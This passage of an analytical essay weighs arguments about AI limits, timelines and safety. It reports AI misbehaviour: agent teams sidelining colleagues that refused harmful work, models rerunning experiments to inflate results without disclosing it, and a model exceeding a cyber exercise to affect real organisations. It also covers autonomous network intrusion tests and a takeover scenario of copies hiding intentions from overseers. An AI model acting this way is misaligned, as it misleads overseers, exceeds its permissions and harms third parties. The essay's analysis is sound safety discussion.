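Twenty agents give half of the maximum possible speed-up, and 10,000 give nearly all of it. The formula leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, which usually grows with the size of the group.

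Amdahl's law limits how much adding agents can speed up a fixed job, but a laboratory with more agents can also take on a bigger job, such as testing 10,000 possible drugs on a computer instead of 20. Faster chips or better algorithms can also shorten sequential steps that consist of computing, but they can't shorten a six-month clinical trial.

Amdahl's law also applies to human review. If reviewing agents' work takes a tenth of the total time, even infinitely fast agents can make the whole process only ten times as fast. So a system that combines people and agents might produce better work than agents alone but still lose business to them because it is slower. As agents get faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, and companies will be more tempted to skip it.

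### When every agent does only its own job

Agents in a group may also work less well together than the formula assumes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, but a missed case would be fatal.

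The two goals in the instructions, catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, were incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it made no mistakes about the others, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

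Teams missed far more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and at most 5 points for two weaker ones. Stronger models did not always have larger gaps, though, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a different task.

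Much of the problem was *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who don't help because each assumes somebody else will. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's code did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down what the whole system had to achieve and to give one agent authority to fix anything that stood in the way. Teams then did about as well as a single agent.

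Missing more cases also saved money, so the low scores don't mean that the teams were less capable. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 tasks with similar conflicts. They found that groups did better than single agents on business goals but worse at following the model's ethical guidelines. In simulated consulting firms, when some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing those agents and finished it without them.

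So a group can behave quite differently from its members, even when all of them are copies of one model, which makes it hard to predict what a large group could do from tests of a single agent. But the failures in these experiments look more like problems of management than a limit on what groups of AI can achieve, because they resemble those of badly run human organisations, and a change in roles largely fixed the sepsis team's problems.

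### Two proofs about fluids

The most impressive result from a large group of AI agents so far is in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give infinite speeds after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

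That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent working nonstop. A single agent might have needed less time, because many of the 10,000 probably explored dead ends or repeated one another's work. But the steps that had to happen in sequence fitted into less than four days, even though mathematicians had worked on the problem for generations.

On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that blow-up can happen with no outside force. This is stronger than the result for a smooth force, because a force of zero is smooth. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes the work, which relied heavily on AI and has a version that a computer can check. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu also proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

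The two proofs don't establish that the harder problem, the unforced one, takes people as well as agents. The two groups used different models and methods, and the second proof came more than two months later. No one has published an attempt at the unforced problem by agents alone with the same resources, so we don't know whether they would have failed or just needed more time.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI's agents relied on human ideas. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the first proof was partly a hybrid achievement too, with an idea from people outside the team.

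### Does a hybrid's success count for AI or against it?

When a person and an AI together do better than a person alone, we learn very little about whether AI has surpassed people, because the AI might be doing nearly all the work or only a little of it. Finding out requires testing the AI alone, which the Swedish trial did not do.

When a pair does better than either partner alone, each must be contributing something, but this doesn't show that the AI is still below human level. In the bird experiment, the AI was clearly the weaker partner, yet it raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90%. A person could likewise improve the work of a machine that is much better than they are, just as a junior nurse can catch a brilliant surgeon's mistake.

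The success of people working with AI counts against only the strictest claim about AI, that people have nothing left to add. Even superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, doesn't require that claim to be true.

Suppose language models can't form a basic new concept. A physicist could supply one, and thousands of agents could then work out its consequences and look for ways to test it. Together they could far surpass any group of people without AI, even though the models still couldn't form such a concept themselves. Their progress would depend on how often people came up with good concepts, so the limit would affect the pace of discovery more than the quality of the results.

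As models improve, people's ability to add value probably depends on what they know that the models don't. In chess, the player and the program see the same board, and people stopped being useful soon after programs became clearly better. A doctor who examines a patient may notice a smell or a hesitation that is missing from the written notes. Goh and colleagues' trial used only written cases, so it didn't test this part of a doctor's work. But this advantage will shrink if clinics give AI cameras and microphones, and a second AI model may become a cheaper and better reviewer than a person.

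People also decide what is worth doing. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligent system would need people to tell it which results they find useful. People could keep that role indefinitely, but choosing what a system should do is different from being good at doing it, just as ordering dinner is different from cooking it well.

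## How should claims about limits change forecasts of when AI surpasses humans?

If one of the limit arguments is right, and systems built in the current paradigm fall short of human experts in some important way, researchers would look for a way around the limit. AI would then surpass people later than it otherwise would have, and the length of the delay would depend on how long the search takes.

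In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about simple neural networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Such a network turns its output on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. It cannot learn to turn on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight would have to exceed t so that either input alone turns the output on. The two weights together could not exceed t, because the output must stay off when both inputs are on, and t could not be negative, because the output must stay off when both inputs are off. No numbers satisfy all three conditions. The proof is correct, but it does not apply to networks with a second layer. Few researchers knew a good way to train those networks until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method that developers still use.

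### A formula for the forecast

To forecast whether AI will surpass human experts by a given date, one can combine two possibilities:

probability by the date = p × a + (1 − p) × b

- p is the probability that the current paradigm is good enough to surpass human experts.
- a is the probability that AI surpasses them by the date if the current paradigm is good enough.
- b is the probability that AI surpasses them by the date if it isn't, which means that somebody has to find a better paradigm in time.

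If a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, someone who puts p at 0.7 should forecast 65%, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If a persuasive limit argument then lowers p to 0.3, the forecast falls to 45%. The forecast changes by the change in p times the difference between a and b, in this case 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

The table adds an earlier and a later date. All the numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

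| Date | a | b | Forecast if p = 0.7 | Forecast if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 31% | 19% |
| 2035 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 65% | 45% |
| 2050 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 89% | 81% |

Lowering p cuts the forecast for 2030 by more than a third but hardly changes the one for 2050, because by then researchers would have had decades to find a replacement. A low p justifies setting b to zero only if the limit applies to every kind of computer, and neither Gödel's theorem nor the complexity of the brain establishes such a limit.

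### What experts expect

Many researchers seem to combine a low p with a fairly high b. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The two surveys asked different people, but their results are consistent if researchers expect a new paradigm within a few decades.

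These dates are not very stable. A similar survey only a year earlier had put the 50% date 13 years later. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the question was about the full automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

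Newer surveys are also hard to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a panel of AI experts expected, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. This is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain of a borderline outcome, with a quarter of the panel calling it rapid, would give much the same answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group with much shorter timelines. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, and their views resembled those common among people who work on AI safety.

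Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In the project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

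In April 2026, one member of the AI Futures Project moved their forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Even the member with the shortest timelines then gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

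The main reason for November's change was a new METR estimate, which suggested that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. However, METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. The forecast could easily move back, because it moved so far on one uncertain estimate.

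The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects such dates altogether. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that scaling up language models will not supply the many key innovations still missing. His doubt about p is close to the majority view in the AAAI survey. But the number of missing innovations does not determine a date unless we also know how quickly they will arrive. Newport dismisses the idea that AI could supply them itself as a trope from the 1960s, but an idea's age does not show that it is false. He also points out that many impressive systems, such as those that predict protein shapes or drive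 cars, have little to do with language models. If anything, this is a reason to raise b, because it gives researchers other designs to build on.

### How have earlier predictions fared?

Predictions that AI will not do something soon have a poor record when the task has clear rules. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but it took 19. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but AI did so in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

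Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but it reached 94% by September. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months often took six to 18 months.

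Early optimists did much worse. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

Simon's programs followed hand-written rules, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onwards that this approach would stall because much human skill cannot be written down as rules. He was largely right about those programs. But neural networks can learn such skills from examples, and about 50 years later they were recognising faces and translating ordinary speech. Dreyfus's argument was a good reason to expect a long delay, but not to expect that machines would never do these things.

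Recent optimists have a mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four wrong predictions were that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site picks the most publicized ones.

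A prediction can also miss its date without being far wrong. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that by September 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to their projects. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario's progress would take 16 months.

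Sceptics were most wrong about games and mathematics, while several of the optimists' recent mistakes were about jobs. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The record therefore supports early dates more strongly for tasks with exact feedback than for "virtually all tasks".

### Can AI find its own next paradigm?

If today's AI can help find a better paradigm, b should be higher. In the first example, raising b from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the sceptic's forecast from 45% to 59% and the optimist's from 65% to 71%. Their forecasts are now 12 points apart instead of 20, even though they disagree just as much about the current paradigm.

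*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds it up further. A simple calculation shows when this would run away. Suppose each doubling of the efficiency of AI software takes k times as much research as the one before, but the improved software does research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months:

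- With k = 1.5, the next doublings take 9 months, then 6.75, and so on. In theory, infinitely many would fit into 48 months.
- With k = 2, every doubling takes 12 months.
- With k = 3, the next doublings take 18 months, then 27, so progress slows down.

Genewein and colleagues call growth of the first kind hyperbolic, and note that in any finite system something slows it long before it becomes infinite. The growth therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. They say nobody knows when this slowdown would happen in AI research.

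Nobody knows k for AI software either. Mukunda argues that discoveries get harder as knowledge grows, and cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled roughly 20 times over that period, so each doubling needed about 16% more researchers, on average, than the one before (18^(1/20) ≈ 1.16). If AI software were similar, k would be well below 2. Mukunda also cites a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that assumes diminishing returns and still gives a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one.

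Inventing a new paradigm may take more originality than making existing software more efficient. If the abstraction barrier is real, it might stop AI from inventing one, which would lower b as well as p. But new paradigms can come partly from recombination. The transformer, for example, is built around attention, which researchers had used in translation programs for about three years before the transformer appeared. Genewein and colleagues also attribute most improvements in algorithms to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs.

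### How well does AI do AI research?

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a direct test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Their task was to invent a method for improving a model after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

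On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that lucky results would make their methods look better, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything they did, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

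Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training but still didn't match its full gain. So AI has trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. However, this was one task, and Epoch compared the models with a successful human paper. Many human researchers would also fail to invent something as good with 3,000 hours of GPU time, and without their results we can't tell how far the models are below a typical researcher.

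AI models show signs of improvement on narrower problems. The forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition network as quickly as possible. Two earlier models mostly shortened the training, from 10.5 passes through the images to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable came up with new ideas.

OpenAI's figures cover everyday research. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research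 tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress, though staff may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over. An intern who finished fewer than half of their three-hour assignments alone would need a lot of supervision. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and choosing what to work on is probably the most important part of finding a new paradigm.

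### Would automated research run out of chips?

Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief, thinks that even perfect AI researchers would soon hit a limit, because research also needs experiments and experiments need chips, according to InternetUA's summary of a podcast. When he ran research at OpenAI in 2024, it was short of GPUs and the networks between them, not engineers. He says believers in runaway self-improvement are simply wrong to reason that automating 50% of researchers' work doubles the speed of progress, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast.

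He estimates that AI companies now make about 35% of the discoveries their GPUs could support. Full automation might raise this to 90%, which would multiply useful research by about 2.6. He compares the effect to the step from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90% to 99% would add only another 10%, so after one big jump, progress would again depend on how quickly people can build chips and data centres.

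McGrew is right that the simple argument leaves out experiments, but his figures are rough guesses, and he treats the best possible use of a GPU as fixed. AI researchers who found more efficient algorithms could run more experiments on the same chips, or learn as much from smaller experiments. These gains must have some limit, because a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one, and testing it at full size takes many chips.

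The present evidence fits both McGrew's view and its opposite. If progress is proportional to the number of useful experiments, automation should make it at most about 2.6 times as fast until companies get more chips. The AI Futures Project's estimate for November was below that limit, at 1.7 times. A lasting speed-up of five or ten times without a matching increase in chips would be strong evidence against McGrew's view.

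Even if McGrew is right, his S-curve could level off above human level. Models already prove famous conjectures, and a further jump as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3 might be enough for them to pass human experts in many more fields. His argument is a good reason to doubt that progress will become explosive, but a much weaker reason to lower p.

### Which observations should move p?

The effect of a new result on the forecast should depend on how much more likely that result would be if the current paradigm were good enough than if it were not. Suppose the probability p that the paradigm is good enough is 0.7, which is odds of 7 to 3. A result that is twice as likely if the paradigm falls short changes the odds to 7 to 6, which lowers p to about 0.54. If the probability that AI surpasses humans by a given date is a = 0.8 when the paradigm is good enough and b = 0.3 when it is not, the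 forecast falls from 65% to 57%.

The best reason to lower p would be a plateau in general ability while developers kept increasing computation and improving their data. A plateau that began when spending stopped growing would be much weaker evidence about the paradigm. It would mainly lower a, because current methods might still work but take longer to pay for.

Continual learning is another good test, since it is among the current paradigm's clearest weaknesses. If a leading model could spend six months in an ordinary job and become as reliable as a good employee, without losing its other skills, p should rise a lot. If well-funded attempts to achieve this fail for several more years, p should fall. Progress in fields with slow or vague feedback would also be informative. Proving another hundred theorems would be weak evidence that AI can run a company, but a model that repeatedly made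 better business plans than experienced managers would be strong evidence for a high p.

Better automated research should mostly raise a and b, because it would speed up work on both the current paradigm and its successors. The proofs about transformers that answer in a single pass should barely change p, since leading models no longer work that way.

Much of the relevant evidence is hard to get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much AI research companies have automated, and proposes measuring this more directly. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,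 outsiders currently depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. Companies that need investors have a reason to publish their successes promptly and delay publishing evidence that progress has slowed.

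## If AI cannot surpass human intelligence, is it safe?

Some people who doubt that AI can surpass human intelligence also conclude that it cannot be catastrophically dangerous. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines without human-level intelligence or a will of their own cannot take power from people. Their mathematical case for a limit on AI's intelligence is weak, but the inference from such a limit to safety deserves separate attention because companies and independent reviewers make a similar inference when they assess real models.

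### Safety because of what a model cannot do

At its best, the inference goes as follows:

1. To take control from people who resist, a machine would have to outwit them in many different situations, and to recover when its plans went wrong.
2. A machine that is worse than people at most of what this takes would fail.
3. So a machine with such a limit cannot take over, whatever its goals are.

The argument is attractive because it relies on limits to what an AI can do, whatever its goals are. Nobody has a reliable way to find out what goals a neural network has acquired, but testers can learn a good deal about what it can do.

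In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic relies partly on this reasoning to assess misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first of the company's eight main claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to act against their developers without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

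Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to train good behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

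So it is reasonable to infer from a model's limits that it is safe. In this case, what the models could not do seems to have reassured the reviewers more than the company's safety measures did.

### Why such a judgement expires

Later models can gain abilities that earlier ones lacked, so an argument that AI is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm covers only particular models at a particular time. It has to be made again for each new model. In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. That judgement may have been right, but it is weak evidence about the risk from the models of 2026.

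Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 40 hours, and today's best model can complete ten-hour tasks half the time. If the length of task that models can manage at that success rate doubles every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, they will reach 40 hours in 14 months. If it grows twelvefold a year, as it roughly did in the year to early 2026, they will reach 40 hours in less than seven months. At the faster rate, a company that reassesses its models every six months would have little room for error.

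After seeing extensive private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Such judgements also become outdated sooner when development speeds up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

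An apparent inability can even disappear without a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 after OpenAI changed two settings, so a tester who relied on its first scores would have underestimated the model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. She adds that companies may simply have taught their models to game the tests of good behaviour.

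A sound argument for a limit on AI would be very valuable for safety, because it would show that models will never gain some ability, however much they are trained. But it would have to cover the abilities that make a model dangerous, and most arguments for limits are about something much broader.

### One skill can be enough

A machine could do great damage with one superhuman skill even if it were mediocre at everything else, just as a forger can copy a doctor's signature without being a better doctor.

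The best recent evidence concerns computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told AI models to break into it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists had reviewed the network's design for security and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

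*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Twelve runs are enough to rule out luck as the main explanation, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

The conditions were easier for the models than a real attack would be. AISI had turned off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a criminal with an ordinary subscription could break into a well-run bank. However, safeguards don't always run. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons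 did not run on 133 million chats with contractors.

The speed of the change is as worrying as the result. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's earlier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in only three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, AISI reports. Eight months later, two models reliably beat a much harder network. Britain's cybersecurity agency responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

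AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI reserves this rating for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Yet GPT-6 Astra still loses more than a quarter of the marks on a test of ordinary office software, so AI can become a serious security risk before it is good at everything.

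A model can also cause harm without anyone asking it to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was its normal practice then, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A model can therefore go beyond its task while still being worse than people at many other things, though nothing about this incident resembles an attempt to take over the world.

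### Numbers can be enough

Suppose a limit held AI at exactly the level of a capable person, in every field and forever. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that this would still not make it safe. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the company that trained the first human-level AI would already own enough chips to run an enormous number of copies:

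copies running for a year = C / (r × 31.5 million)

- C is the number of operations used in training.
- r is the number of operations per second that one copy needs.
- 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year.

With C = 10^30 and r = 10^14, there would be about 300 million copies. Karnofsky similarly estimated several hundred million, a workforce far larger than any army or company. If those copies shared a goal that conflicted with ours, they could earn money, recruit human allies and secure their own computers without any of them being a genius.

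His number now looks too high for the first such systems, because training has turned out to need less computation than he assumed. With C = 10^26, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, the same formula gives about 30,000 copies. But a large company has much more computing power than one training run uses. A 1-gigawatt campus that uses half its electricity for cooling and other equipment could power about 500,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At a tenth of their full speed, those chips could run roughly a million copies, or 100,000 if each copy needs 10^15 operations a second, the amount Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain.

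Karnofsky's argument is weaker where it assumes that the copies would act together. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which could help them cooperate without much communication. But today's teams of agents lose track of who is responsible for what, and a much larger group would probably have the same problem. The copies would also have to hide their intentions from the people who run the data centre, who can read their messages and cut the power. The argument therefore doesn't establish that human-level AI would defeat us, but it does undermine the idea that AI would have to be smarter than people to do so.

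### Handing over control a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could harm people without attacking them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, these institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

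They also expect the changes to reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend more on lobbying, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less to fear from voters. Oil states are a rough precedent, since rulers who can fund an army with oil revenue often give their citizens little say. People might still hold elections and own property, but neither would have much effect on what happens.

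AI can replace workers without surpassing them if it costs employers less. Suppose a clerk costs $40,000 a year, processes 10,000 forms and gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs $50 to fix. The total is $50,000 a year. An AI that costs $2,000 a year and gets 4% of the same forms wrong would bring the total to $22,000, so the employer would save $28,000 a year by using it, even with twice as many errors.

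Many jobs are not like this, and a model that can't learn on the job would leave people in charge of much work. AI has also had no large effect on employment so far. I find the start of this process easier to believe than the end, because people who are losing influence usually notice and object. A democracy could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds while voters still had the power to insist on it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voters lose this power as the process continues, so waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late.

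### Can institutions contain the danger?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Inventing a more capable model takes much less time than building useful products with it and persuading hospitals or courts to rely on them, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

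Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A model has only the powers that people give it, such as access to a bank account or permission to change a program. A company can withhold these powers, limit them or have a person approve each use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep such controls because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, and they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. Unlike the arguments that AI's intelligence is limited, this case for safety doesn't fail if AI becomes better than people at many tasks.

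They predicted that AI would not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This doesn't refute the prediction, because donors may want to give to charity, but it makes it harder to count on human resistance to persuasion.

Slow adoption protects against some dangers much better than others. If a hospital takes ten years to trust an AI with prescriptions, the AI can't harm patients with wrong prescriptions in the meantime. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt AI, and a hospital that is slow to adopt AI may also be slow to fix security flaws in its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. AI has found about a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, for example, but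 a patch protects only the computers on which somebody installs it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on people continuing to supervise AI agents, even though faster agents will make companies more tempted to skip supervision. Regulation could reduce that temptation. Their argument is stronger than the argument that AI is safe because its intelligence has a limit, but it supports maintaining good institutions, and treating it as a guarantee of safety would weaken those institutions.

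### Could a ceiling on language models make matters worse?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain might behave, agrees with many sceptics that language models will level off before they reach AGI. He draws nearly the opposite conclusion about safety. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), a pair of forum posts, he argues roughly as follows:

1. People can do things that evolution never prepared them for, such as building rockets. This suggests that the brain uses a fairly simple and general learning method, which nobody has yet worked out.
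2. Somebody will eventually find it, and by then the world will have more than enough chips to run it.
3. Early versions will look unimpressive. Going from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take very little further research, perhaps 30 person-years or less.
4. Language models pick up many human habits, including decent ones, by imitating text. A system that learned mainly from reward would not, and might pursue its goals ruthlessly.

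If he is right, a ceiling on today's models would give people more time but leave them poorly prepared. Companies and governments would have spent years learning to manage language models, but the dangerous system would be something else. They might also have stopped worrying because language models had disappointed them.

The first step is the most doubtful. Even if the brain's basic method is simple, a child takes many years to become a capable adult, and a machine using the same method might also need a lot of training and engineering. Byrnes can point to how quickly AlphaGo Zero surpassed people, but Go has exact rules and a definite winner, and researchers had worked on Go programs for decades. Transformers also became powerful only after years of building larger models, which gave people time to see what was coming.

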